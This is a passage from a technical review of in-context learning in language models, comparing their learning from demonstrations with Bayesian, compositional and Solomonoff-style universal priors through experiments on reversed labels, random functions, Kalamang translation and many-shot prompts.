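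A mixture that gave the simple predictor less weight could lose more, so Zenil and colleagues followed six models for 256 digits to see whether their losses levelled off. Three models' losses levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits, as would those of a mixture that gave the simple predictor a weight between 2^(−7) and 2^(−13). The worst sequence for these three consisted of random digits. The other three models kept falling further behind the simple predictor.

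These figures matter for the lower limit on the number of answers a learner needs, which depends on c, the weight the learner gives to random answers. If c were between 2^(−7) and 2^(−13), the limit for a deterministic yes-or-no task with a prior weight of 2^(−40) would be between 26 and 32 answers. The experiment gives no value of c for the models whose losses kept growing. Fast learning by such a model might reflect overconfidence rather than a high prior weight on the task.

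Zenil and colleagues also tried to measure whether models favour programs with short descriptions, using how steeply the models' losses rise with description length. A score of 0 matches the program-weighted mixture, and a score of 1 matches the simple predictor, which ignores description length. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score fell from 1.42 in the smallest model to 0.08 in the largest, which looks like a growing preference for short programs. In the Gemma 4 family, it rose from 0.70 to 1.63.

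The measure depended on how the digits were written. Adding a space after each digit changed the result for one Gemma model from 2.47 to −1.74. The analysis also discarded the probability that the models put on symbols other than the three digits, which reached 83% in one model. Zenil and colleagues conclude that they have established no effect of model size in either direction. Their results show that these models don't behave like one particular mixture, but leave open whether they favour simple or familiar sequences.

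### Curves drawn from known random processes

Functions of real numbers allow a comparison that doesn't depend on a programming language. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) drew functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A formula called a kernel specifies how strongly a function's values at two inputs are correlated, depending on the distance between the inputs. They used the squared exponential kernel, which produces very smooth curves, and the Matérn ½ kernel, which produces jagged ones. They also varied the length scale, the distance over which values remain similar.

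Akata and colleagues tested Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 200 functions of each kind. Each prompt listed 0 to 49 pairs of X and Y values, with some noise added to Y, and the model had to predict Y at a new X. The researchers compared the models with Gaussian process regression, the Bayesian method for functions drawn from a known kernel, and with a rule that copies the Y value of the nearest listed X.

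The Qwen models' errors were well below those expected from copying and generally approached those of the Bayesian method as examples accumulated. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest. On functions with a short length scale, the models had lower errors than the Bayesian method after a few examples. No method can do better on average than an ideal learner with the right prior, so the comparison was either imperfect or affected by chance.

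No training text could contain all these random curves, so a prior over a fixed list of functions can't explain the results. The models must have been able to adapt to a broad family of curves. Nearby inputs on these curves tend to have similar outputs, so the results support a preference for simplicity in the sense of regularity. But many of the tables and measurement series that people write also have this property, so the training text may have included other curves from this family, even though each tested curve was new.

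Not all models had this ability. In the Llama family, only the 70-billion-parameter model sometimes beat the copying rule. Both Mistral models did very poorly, and the larger one did worse. Gemma 3 models did better than either family.

Akata and colleagues then tested which kernel best described the models' expectations. After each set of examples, they calculated how probable the model's prediction was under Gaussian processes with different kernels. With one input variable, the predictions were most probable under the jagged kernel and least probable under the smooth one. With three or four, the smooth kernel fitted best. People are thought to favour smooth functions, so the result for one variable looked like a difference between human and model priors.

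The measure is itself biased towards jagged kernels, however, because their predictions are less definite and so errors are penalised less. In an invented example, two kernels both predict a value of 2, the first with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second with 0.3. If the model answers 2.3, the second kernel gives that answer about 18 times the probability density, even though both kernels predicted the same value. Akata and colleagues confirmed the bias by applying their measure to predictions from Gaussian processes with a smooth kernel. The measure wrongly attributed these predictions to the jagged kernel.

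As a correction, they assumed that a model's answers contain extra random error and estimated a single amount of it for all the kernels. In some cases, this made the language models' predictions more probable under smooth kernels, but a preference for short length scales remained. The evidence that these models expect jagged curves is therefore weak, though they may expect functions to vary over shorter distances than the experiment's smoothest functions did.

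Further training gave more direct evidence that familiarity matters. Akata and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on smooth functions for up to 10,000 steps, changing only a small set of added weights. Its errors on new functions came closer to those of the Bayesian method. Training on the correct answers tended to make its predictions for jagged functions fit the Gaussian processes less well. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for small errors, improved the fit for both kinds of function. The kernels and the new functions were no simpler than before, so the model learned faster because of the functions it had been trained on.

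## Learning tasks that contradict habit or need new knowledge

Prior weights add up to one, so a model that gives a lot of weight to familiar tasks must give little to most others, and it should learn those more slowly. Researchers have tested this on tasks that reverse a familiar one and on tasks that depend on facts missing from the training text.

### What a reversed label costs

Suppose the demonstrations label positive film reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive". A program for ordinary sentiment classification could perform this reversed task with one short extra instruction that swaps the labels. A universal program prior would therefore give the two tasks fairly similar weights. A prior learned from human text should favour the ordinary task much more strongly, because people rarely call praise negative.

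A learner that is undecided between two labels gains one bit from seeing the right one. A learner that has put nearly all its probability on the wrong label incurs a much larger loss. In an invented example, a learner starts with a probability of 99% on the ordinary task, 0.1% on the reversed task and 0.9% on the hypothesis that the labels are random. When the first reversed label appears, the learner had given it a probability of only 0.001 + 0.009 ÷ 2 = 0.0055, so its log loss is 7.5 bits. If both tasks are deterministic, that one label also rules out the ordinary task:

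| Reversed demonstrations seen | Probability of the reversed task | Probability of random labels | Log loss on the next reversed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 7.51 bits |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.76 bits |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.61 bits |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.44 bits |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.29 bits |

The learner's total regret approaches ten bits, as expected for a prior weight of 1 in 1,000, but three quarters of it comes from the first label. The reversed task becomes the most probable after four demonstrations, even if the learner expects 10% of labels to be wrong under either task.

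With arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B", the learner has no reason to prefer one assignment to the other, so choosing between them takes one bit of information. A prior of this kind predicts that a model will learn ordinary labels fastest, arbitrary labels next and reversed labels last, but it doesn't predict a long delay for the reversed labels. If a model still hasn't learned the reversed task after dozens of demonstrations, either the task's prior weight was far below 0.1% or something else is slowing the model down.

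### Experiments with reversed and unrelated labels

Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tested several families of older models. They reversed the labels on six two-label tasks, gave 16 demonstrations per label, and scored the answers by the ordinary labels, so a model that fully adopted the reversed rule would score near zero. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it followed the reversed labels on more than three quarters of the questions. Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31%. Small models' scores hardly changed, and even the largest GPT-3 model's score fell only to about chance.

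Poor use of the evidence is a more plausible explanation for GPT-3's result than low prior weight on the reversed task. For a Bayesian learner that expects 10% of labels to be wrong, 32 consistently reversed labels provide 27 bits of evidence for the reversed task over random labels. To remain undecided between the two, the learner would have to start with about 150 million times more weight on random labels, which is unlikely.

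Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, and large models gained more as demonstrations per label rose from 2 to 16. With eight demonstrations per label, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored above 80% at recognising hate speech and at judging whether one sentence follows from another, while two earlier models in the same family scored close to chance. In another test, each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the label depended on whether a weighted sum of those numbers, with hidden weights, passed a threshold. Code-davinci-002 beat chance by 19 percentage points, and the other two models by no more than 9.

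Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override what they learned in training, but later results contradict a strict size threshold. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned reversed labels on tasks where the prompt contains the information needed to answer. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model followed reversed sentiment labels on about half the questions after eight demonstrations, the most he tried. He takes this as a sign that small models can't learn the reversed rule. But one reversed demonstration lowered accuracy on the original labels by only 5–10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the model may have needed more demonstrations.

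In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) measured learning curves from no demonstrations to as many as the prompt could hold. The models learned ordinary labels fastest, then arbitrary ones, then reversed ones, which is the order a concentrated prior predicts. They learned "A" for negative and "B" for positive about as easily as the opposite assignment.

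The curves for reversed labels also levelled off. The models did better than guessing, but even with a full prompt they remained less certain than with ordinary labels. A low prior weight can't explain a permanent gap, because even a low weight puts a finite limit on a Bayesian learner's total regret. If a model lost 0.2 bits more per answer on reversed labels indefinitely, the extra loss would reach 10 bits after 50 answers and 100 after 500, eventually exceeding any such limit. The prompts were full, so Kossen and colleagues couldn't test whether the gap would close with more examples.

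The plateau may occur because the models give less weight to earlier demonstrations. When Kossen and colleagues switched from ordinary to reversed labels partway through a prompt, or the other way round, the recent demonstrations had more influence on the models' predictions. A model that relies mainly on the last few demonstrations can't keep accumulating evidence. Kossen and colleagues also told the models that the labels were reversed. This helped at first, as a higher prior weight on the reversed task would, but stopped helping as demonstrations accumulated.

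Training after pretraining also affects the result. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version trained further to follow instructions. Flan-PaLM was better at learning unrelated labels but worse at learning reversed ones. No version of it scored below random guessing against the original labels, as a model that followed the reversed labels would. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes training instruction-tuned models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels. This raised their accuracy on reversed labels from well below random guessing to about that level or slightly above, although the training included no reversed labels. Slow learning of reversed labels is therefore evidence about the trained model's effective prior, but not necessarily about the text it learned from.

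### Pictures that contradict expectations

More recently, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. Some of the questions have a usual answer that is wrong for the picture, such as how many legs a three-legged peacock has or what shape a diamond-shaped stop sign is. Others are about an animal's colour, the direction an object faces, or where one object is relative to another. The main test used 510 images that contradicted expectations and 650 that didn't. Prompts contained up to 32 demonstrations, with both kinds of image where possible.

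A Bayesian learner would have to decide whether the task is to report what is visible or to recall what is typical. A picture of a two-legged peacock fits both tasks, so only pictures that contradict what is typical help it decide.

With 16 demonstrations, the 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 percentage points on contradictory images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on contradictory images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the contradictory images. The larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 demonstrations.

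Some expectations were much harder to overcome than others. On contradictory images, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 96.7% for animals' colours, but only from 4.2% to 35.8% for numbers of legs. The model initially gave many of the correct leg counts a probability near zero.

Wang and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty with legs came from expectations by blocking the parts of the model's image representation that encoded the kind of animal. Without demonstrations, this raised accuracy on all the leg questions from 32.1% to 46.3%, while blocking the same number of random parts lowered it to 28.2%. Information about the kind of animal was evidently causing some of the errors. With 16 demonstrations and nothing blocked, accuracy was 54.4%.

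Poor counting caused other errors. On pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where the model has no typical number to recall, demonstrations didn't reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. A model can infer that it should count and still count incorrectly. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that the model's prior gives counting little weight.

### Translation into a language missing from the training text

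Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with so little written material that language models had learned almost nothing about it. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced a test called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model translates between Kalamang and English with a grammar book in its prompt. The book was written for linguists and contains explanations and more than 1,000 translated example sentences.

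Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated these parts. They gave different combinations to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored the translations with chrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100:

| Material in the prompt | Length in words and punctuation marks | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
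|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's translated words and sentences | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's sentence pairs, the word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

The explanations make up about four fifths of the book but added little to the translated examples. Aycock and colleagues found that the share of the test's vocabulary in a prompt predicted its score, and that the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the extra words they covered.

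The same model scored 42.5 into Nepali and 65.2 into English without any examples. The Nepali test used different sentences, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the amount of material needed differs greatly. Three pairs of 12-word sentences, which are more than enough for French, contain 72 words, while the last prompt in the table is about 400 times as long.

Most of this difference would arise under any prior. The word list has 3,813 entries. Even a learner that already knew every Kalamang word on the list and every English translation, but not which went together, would need about 40,000 bits to pair them up. This information isn't in the training text, so the prompt has to supply it, as it would for a learner with a universal program prior. Translation into Kalamang is also as familiar a kind of task as translation into French. For both reasons, the contrast with French is weak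 evidence that models favour familiar kinds of rule.

A model can also fail to use the facts it is given. Aycock and colleagues showed Gemini only the book's sentence pairs that most resembled the sentence it had to translate. With these prompts, which averaged 800 words, Gemini scored 38.9 when translating into Kalamang, compared with 26.6 when the prompt contained all of the book's sentence pairs. The longer prompt included everything in the shorter ones, so Gemini's problem there was finding the relevant examples.

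In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) showed that training can improve this skill. Their prompts contained dictionary entries, a few sentence pairs and, where available, passages from a grammar book. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for good translations between other languages, then tested it on Kalamang. With the same material in the prompt, its score for translating into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6 on a similar scale, so part of its earlier difficulty came from how it used the prompt.

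The researchers also trained a copy of the model directly on the correct translations. It did better than the rewarded model on varieties of Romansh, a language in the training set, and slightly better than the original on Kalamang. But on four other languages outside the training set, it scored much lower than before this training.

New facts don't always take thousands of words to learn. Kossen and colleagues asked models which of two people had written each message, using private messages that could not have been in any training text. All but one of the models beat guessing, and the larger LLaMA-2 models did better. Two people's writing may differ in ways a model already recognises, such as punctuation or length, so a few examples can be enough to link those differences to names.

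### Learning curves with hundreds of demonstrations

Modern prompts can hold hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, so researchers can follow slow learning over many more examples. According to *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2024 that prompts with hundreds of examples can match fine-tuning on some tasks, including translation. However, *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) found that more demonstrations improved classification and summarisation but had no clear effect on translation or reasoning.

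*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) studied classification tasks with up to 151 labels, such as sorting customers' requests by purpose. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model adapted to long prompts by an average of 36.8 points across five datasets. On some of the datasets, accuracy kept rising beyond 2,000 demonstrations.

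These long curves don't imply tiny prior weights. Ten demonstrations can illustrate at most ten of the 151 labels. If all the labels were equally common, seeing every one would take about 845 random demonstrations on average. Until a label appears in a demonstration, the learner has to guess from its name what belongs under it.

The number of demonstrations a model needs also depends on how they are chosen. On a dataset of banking questions, selecting demonstrations that resembled the test question raised accuracy by 51.5 points when the prompt held one demonstration, but by only 4.9 points when it held 1,500. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) found that for translation from English into ten languages with little training text, 50 selected examples worked about as well as 250 random ones, and 250 about as well as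 1,000. The same model would therefore seem to need four or five times as much evidence for the same task if its learning curve were measured with random demonstrations instead of selected ones.

Bertsch and colleagues suggest that models benefit from long prompts mainly because they can look up similar examples, not because they combine all the examples into a better rule. When the researchers prevented distant examples from influencing one another, but let the test question draw on all of them, performance was nearly the same. If the models are looking up examples, a slowly rising curve measures how soon the prompt contains a close match for each question, and is weak evidence about the prior weight of any general rule.

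### Separating low prior weight from other causes

Reversed labels support the argument better than Kalamang does, because the model needs no new facts and can already tell positive reviews from negative ones. The order in which Kossen and colleagues' models learned ordinary, arbitrary and reversed labels is hard to explain without a prior that favours familiar pairings. It is also evidence against a universal prior that hasn't been updated on any text, since such a prior wouldn't connect praise with the word "positive". But because the labels mark a distinction the model already makes, the results can't show how much weight it gives to unfamiliar distinctions.

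How slowly a model learns a task is harder to interpret than the order in which it learns tasks. An experimenter could state the rule in the prompt and compare the result with learning from demonstrations alone. If a model follows the rule when told but takes many demonstrations to infer it, the cause must be a low prior weight or weak updating, not a lack of skill. If it makes the same mistakes even when told, as a model that can't count would, the learning curve reveals little about its prior. When Kossen and colleagues told their models that the labels were reversed, performance still plateaued, which suggests that those models had trouble applying the rule as well as inferring it.

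## Whether a universal prior that has read the corpus would learn as fast

People rarely call praise "negative" in a language model's training corpus, so a learner that started with a universal program prior and then read that corpus would, like the model, learn ordinary labels faster than reversed ones. This is the most serious objection to the argument, which compares a model trained on trillions of words with a learner that has read nothing.

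The objection makes the argument's conclusion less informative without making it false. Fast learning of familiar tasks would show that the model had learned from its training text, but not whether its prior is any narrower than a universal one.

### What a task costs after the corpus

The conditional description length of a task T given a corpus C, written K(T | C), is the number of bits in the shortest program that performs T when it can read C. Specifying English-to-French translation from scratch takes about 280,000 bits, by the earlier rough estimate. A program that can read the corpus doesn't have to contain a dictionary, because it can build one from texts published in both languages. It needs only the instructions for doing so, which can be short because description length doesn't count running time.

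A short calculation links this number to learning speed. Let M(C) be the probability that a universal program prior gives to text beginning with C, and let ℓ be the number of characters in C. Any program that prints C can be turned into a longer program that does two things:

1. It runs the original program until ℓ characters have appeared, and these are C.
2. It then runs the shortest program for T, with C available, to produce the answers.

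The additions take K(T | C) bits for the task, K(ℓ) bits to state the length of the corpus, and a fixed number of bits, c, for the instructions that join the parts. Together, the longer programs have a weight of at least M(C) × 2^(−[K(T | C) + K(ℓ) + c]). Dividing by M(C) gives the weight of T for a learner that has just read the corpus:

w(T | C) ≥ 2^(−[K(T | C) + K(ℓ) + c]).

The learner's regret on the task is therefore at most K(T | C) + K(ℓ) + c bits, if it has to predict only the answers, not the inputs. The standard chain rule for description lengths has a similar error term, since the joint description length of corpus and task equals K(C) + K(T | C) only to within a term proportional to the logarithm of the total.

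A corpus of 10 trillion words has about 60 trillion characters. Stating a number of that size in a code that marks its own end takes about 56 bits, or fewer if the number is round. This is negligible next to 280,000 bits, but it matters for a prompt with ten yes-or-no labels. A learner that guesses 50–50 on every label incurs only ten bits of regret, so a limit above 56 bits guarantees nothing for that prompt. The three sentence pairs in the earlier translation example supplied 216 bits, which could cover the 56 and leave 160 for the other two terms.

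These are upper limits, and a universal learner might do much better. For example, it could treat the prompt as one more document instead of counting characters to find where the corpus ends. Suppose that one document in a million is a list of reviews sorted into positive and negative. Recognising the prompt as such a list takes about 20 bits, which the heading, the format and the first review could supply before any label appears, and ten labels would then be plenty. So the objection is plausible even for very short prompts, but the general theorem is too loose to support it there, so it depends on how often similar documents occur in the corpus.

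The calculation also limits how much reading the corpus could hurt the learner. A program for T can ignore the corpus, so K(T | C) is at most a few bits more than the task's ordinary description length. Even a strange task keeps some weight if a short program describes it, so reading the corpus can't explain why learning of reversed labels levelled off in Kossen and colleagues' experiments.

### Documents instead of one long sequence

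A corpus consists of separate documents whose order means little, but Solomonoff's learner predicts a single sequence. Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that joining the documents can add information that they don't contain. For example, if someone had sorted the documents first, the learner would also learn their order.

Young's alternative uses a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1931. If an endless series of observations is equally probable in any order, a learner can treat them as independent draws from one unknown distribution and try to work out which distribution it is. Young's learner does this with priors on two levels. Each universal machine Uᵢ defines its own Solomonoff prior over documents, Pᵢ, and a hyperprior H gives a weight to each machine. The probability of a set of documents is

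P(x₁, …, xₙ) = the sum over machines of H(Uᵢ) × Pᵢ(x₁) × … × Pᵢ(xₙ).

Reading a document multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that machine gave the document. Suppose a machine with French vocabulary built in starts with 2^(−50) times the weight of a plain machine, but saves one bit on each document. After 50 documents the two have equal weight, and after 60 the French one is ahead by about 1,000 to 1. The learner then predicts a prompt as it would any new document. It doesn't have to specify where the corpus ends, so the K(ℓ) term disappears.

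Young's error bound follows in the same way as the limit on a mixture's regret. If machine U generated the documents, the learner's total log loss exceeds that of U by less than

log₂(1 ÷ H(U)) bits,

however many documents there are. If H(U) is 2^(−1,000,000) and the corpus has a billion documents, the average excess is below 0.001 bits per document. Young also shows that the expected excess on a new document from the same source shrinks towards zero as the corpus grows.

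This strongly supports the objection for typical documents, but an average can hide large errors on rare ones. If one document in a million is a list of demonstrations, the corpus contains 1,000 such lists. The bound would allow an excess of nearly 1,000 bits on each of them, as long as the learner predicted everything else almost perfectly. It therefore guarantees little about predictions on a prompt that resembles few training documents.

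Young's learner is as incomputable as Solomonoff's. Young cites a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues as practical support for treating documents separately. In that study, language models trained better when they couldn't draw on neighbouring, unrelated documents.

### The choice of machine

Young also proves that after reading any set of documents, this learner makes the same predictions that Solomonoff's learner would make on some other universal machine. Reading a corpus therefore amounts to changing the programming language in which the learner measures description length.

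Reading rules out every program that fails to print the corpus, but this is compatible with a universal machine's ability to run every program. For any task, some program prints the corpus and then performs the task, so no task's weight falls to zero. Young's theorem doesn't establish the converse, that some text could turn a given machine into any other. A text can distinguish programs only by what they print, and many different programs print the same text.

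Whoever chooses the machine at the start can also build in knowledge that would otherwise come from reading. In a language with English-to-French translation as a built-in instruction, the program for translation might take 10 bits instead of 280,000. A learner with a universal prior based on that language could translate after three sentence pairs without having read anything. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved a related result, which *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review from Google DeepMind, uses to justify training on human text. If programs are drawn from almost any computable distribution that gives every program some probability, instead of by coin flips, their outputs follow Solomonoff's prior for another universal machine. So a prior can strongly favour programs that suit human tasks and still be universal.

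The first step of the argument therefore needs a plain machine, chosen without regard to the tasks. Universality alone is too weak a requirement. Sterkenburg notes that if two universal machines are chosen after the sequence, the ratio of the probabilities they assign to it can be anything. If the machines are fixed in advance, their average description lengths per symbol converge as a sequence grows, but this doesn't guarantee that their predictions agree on every sequence. Young cites a more extreme result from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which concerns learners that act as well as predict. For any way of behaving in any environment, there is a universal machine that makes that behaviour optimal by Solomonoff's standard.

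This choice of machine matters less for familiar tasks when the corpus is large. A plain machine can imitate the one with built-in translation by first reading a 280,000-bit description of it. A learner on the plain machine therefore loses at most about 280,000 bits more than a learner on the other, over the corpus and the prompt together. The corpus contains many millions of translated words, so the plain learner has probably incurred nearly all of this extra loss before the prompt begins. After that, the two should learn translation about equally fast.

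If a task has nothing to do with the corpus, a machine with that task built in still has its full advantage when the prompt begins. So the choice of machine matters most for unfamiliar tasks, which are also the tasks that could best reveal whether a model's prior is universal.

### A prior built from the corpus's own operations

*A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* assumes that a grammar with a finite set of rules generates every document, a middle ground between a fixed list of tasks and all possible programs. The derivation of a document is a tree in which each node applies one rule. A rule can pass an object, such as a country, to the branches below it, or repeat a branch for several objects.

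In this theory, a task's description length D is the number of nodes in a tree that expresses it. "Give the capital" takes two nodes in the paper's example, because the grammar already has a rule for capitals. The names of the capitals come with the rule and add nothing to D. This deals with the problem in the nationality example, where most of the description length was facts the model had already learned.

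A prompt applies the same task to many inputs, so the theory also needs a measure of how much complexity repetition adds. This measure, the iteration complexity Rₙ, is roughly the number of extra nodes needed to apply an operation to n different objects instead of one. Lists and tables are examples of such repetition in ordinary text. If the grammar has a rule for repeating a branch, Rₙ can be as low as 1. In an ordinary context-free grammar, which can't share objects between branches, Rₙ is infinite when n is greater than 1.

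The main theorem concerns an ideal predictor trained on unlimited text from the grammar. It makes one prediction for each of n inputs, having seen the correct answers to all the earlier ones. Averaged over random choices of inputs,

number of wrong answers ≤ constant × (Rₙ + D).

The proof resembles the one for the earlier limit on mistakes. Each extra node lowers a tree's probability by at most a fixed factor, so the predictor gives a well-structured prompt at least a certain probability, which limits its total log loss on the prompt. Some of that loss is unavoidable because the inputs are random, and the rest limits the number of wrong answers. If Rₙ grows more slowly than n, the error rate must therefore fall towards zero as the prompt gets longer.

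The constant depends on the grammar but not on the task or the number of objects, so naming capitals is no harder to learn for 10,000 places than for 100. But the theorem doesn't give the constant's value, so we can't use it to predict how many demonstrations a particular task needs. If the grammar could express every computation, D would become ordinary description length and the predictor would have a universal prior. The theorem would then be close to the classical result for Solomonoff's learner.

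The experiments used an artificial world of 30 objects and 10 random functions, each of which maps every object to an object. Transformers with 14 to 85 million parameters were each trained on one of four kinds of text about this world. The test tasks included applying a function, applying two in succession, and finding an object that satisfies a logical formula. The prompts did not mark which symbols were inputs, answers or separators.

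The largest models, with 14 demonstrations, gave these results:

- Models trained on documents from five HMMs, similar to those in GINC, failed on the test tasks.
- Models trained on lists of inputs and function values learned to apply a function, but nothing more complicated.
- Models trained on documents from a small grammar with loops, variables and conditions were nearly perfect at applying functions and at the simpler logical tasks, and did better than chance on every group of tasks.

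The results also matched more specific predictions of the theorem. Logical tasks with longer formulas tended to need more demonstrations. Increasing the number of functions to 20 or 30 made tasks harder, but increasing the number of objects to 100 or 300 didn't. In tests at a single model size, removing loops or variables from the grammar left models unable to learn from prompts, while removing conditions did no obvious harm. Removing the few training documents that contained anything like a test prompt, under 0.02% of the total, didn't change the pattern of accuracies much.

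A further experiment came closer to testing whether models can learn new combinations. The researchers chose two functions that never occurred in the same training document and used both in one task. Accuracy on the logical tasks barely changed, except for a drop on some of the longest formulas. But when the task was to apply one of these functions to the result of the other, even the largest model failed. When the demonstrations included the intermediate result before the answer, even the smallest model succeeded. The models probably failed because they had to do both steps at once, rather than because their prior gave the combination a low weight.

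OpenAI's text-davinci-003 showed a similar pattern on tasks that reverse, shift or swap letters in ten-letter strings. There are more than 100 trillion such strings, so the model had probably never seen most of the test items. It needed fewer demonstrations for tasks with shorter formulas, and intermediate steps helped it combine operations. But the operations are familiar, so this result is about equally consistent with a compositional prior and a universal prior that has read the corpus.

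### Tasks with no prior weight

If a learner's prior covers only a finite list of tasks, demonstrations can't teach it a task outside that list. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* adds that no other kind of prompt can either. But for any single task to which the prior gives positive weight, some prompt makes an ideal learner almost certain of that task.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* describes a way round this limit. If a plan divides the new task into familiar subtasks, the model can carry them out one at a time and never has to identify the whole task. With N demonstrations of each step, the theorem gives

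total error ≤ the sum over steps k of [βₖ × e^(−αₖN) + εₖ].

Here αₖ measures how quickly demonstrations distinguish subtask k from the alternatives, βₖ covers difficulties that don't depend on N, and εₖ is the model's departure from the ideal learner. Errors add up across steps, so one weak step can make an otherwise good plan fail. Four steps with errors of 1% each give a total error of at most 4%, but if one step's error rises to 20%, the limit becomes 23%.

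The researchers tested this with seven-digit addition on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which they first trained on six-digit addition. They then compared two plans for solving the seven-digit problems. The first used only six-digit addition, one-digit addition, multiplication by ten and a final step to combine the results, and the model was trained on 10,000 more examples of each operation. The second included seven-digit additions as intermediate steps, which the model couldn't do reliably. The model's confidence in the correct output was steadier from step to step with the first plan, and the model did worse with the second plan than when it answered directly. Only the operations in the first plan received the extra training, so the comparison also reflects that difference.

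In this work, the model receives the plan, which is itself evidence about the task. Choosing four steps from 1,000 familiar operations takes about 40 bits. The plan supplies those bits, so the model doesn't need a prior that favours the combination. But if a model finds the plan from the demonstrations alone, its effective prior must have given the combination some weight. A model could therefore succeed with a supplied plan even if its prior covered only a finite list of tasks.

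### What the three priors predict

The predictions below assume an ideal Bayesian learner that is given only demonstrations, not a plan. A task is wholly novel if the corpus contains neither the task nor convenient parts for building it.

| Prior at the start of the prompt | Familiar task | New combination of familiar operations | Wholly novel task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite latent-concept mixture | Fast, especially if the task is common in the corpus | Never learned, though a listed task may give some of the same answers | Never learned |
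| Compositional prior | Fast | Fairly fast, but slower for longer combinations | Slow if a long combination can express it, otherwise never learned |
| Universal program prior updated on the corpus | Fast | Fairly fast, with a cost close to the bits needed to name and join the operations | Learned eventually, with a cost of at most about its program length plus a fixed amount |

Learning new combinations counts against a finite list, and the small models trained on a grammar did learn some of them.

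The other two priors are harder to tell apart. A corpus that includes computer code contains operations such as loops, conditions and storing a value. With unlimited memory, combinations of these can express any program, which would make the compositional prior a universal prior on a machine that favours familiar operations. The practical difference would then be how much longer the program for a strange task becomes when it has to be built from familiar parts.

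The best models' high scores on short F programs show that their priors extend well beyond the tasks common in human text. But program length in F did not predict well which tasks were hard for the models, so these results give little support to a universal prior based on F. They don't rule out a universal prior based on a machine closer to human habits.

### Whether models approximate Solomonoff's learner

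Some researchers go further than the objection requires and treat language models as approximations to Solomonoff's learner. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* supports this by turning a trained model into programs that print a given text. Each program contains a compressed version of the text, the number of steps needed to decode it, and a random seed for generating a continuation. Adding up 2^(−program length) over all seeds gives a sum that can't exceed Solomonoff's M, because M also counts every other program that prints the text. Training lowers the model's loss, which shortens the compressed text and brings the sum closer to M. The next-token probabilities derived from this sum approximately match the model's own.

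The construction would work for any computable predictor, including one that only counts letters. A better predictor gets closer to M, but the proof doesn't show that a language model gets close. The construction also builds the trained model into the universal machine, so the model's weights add nothing to program length. The result again depends on the choice of machine, because everything the model learned is counted as part of the programming language. According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of the work calls the result a "computable surrogate" and openly assumes that it is already close to Solomonoff's prior.

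Zenil and colleagues argue that next-token training can't by itself produce Solomonoff's learner, because it rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its data and doesn't give shorter programs more weight. They accept that a model might still learn program-like procedures. Their argument is right about the objective, but the training data can supply the missing weighting. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that if random programs generated the training text, a model that matched its probabilities perfectly would match a mixture that gives shorter programs more weight. With human text, the outcome depends on how closely the tasks in that text resemble such a mixture. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* also finds that the objective itself favours simplicity, since minimising next-token loss jointly minimises training error and the complexity of the model learned from the context.

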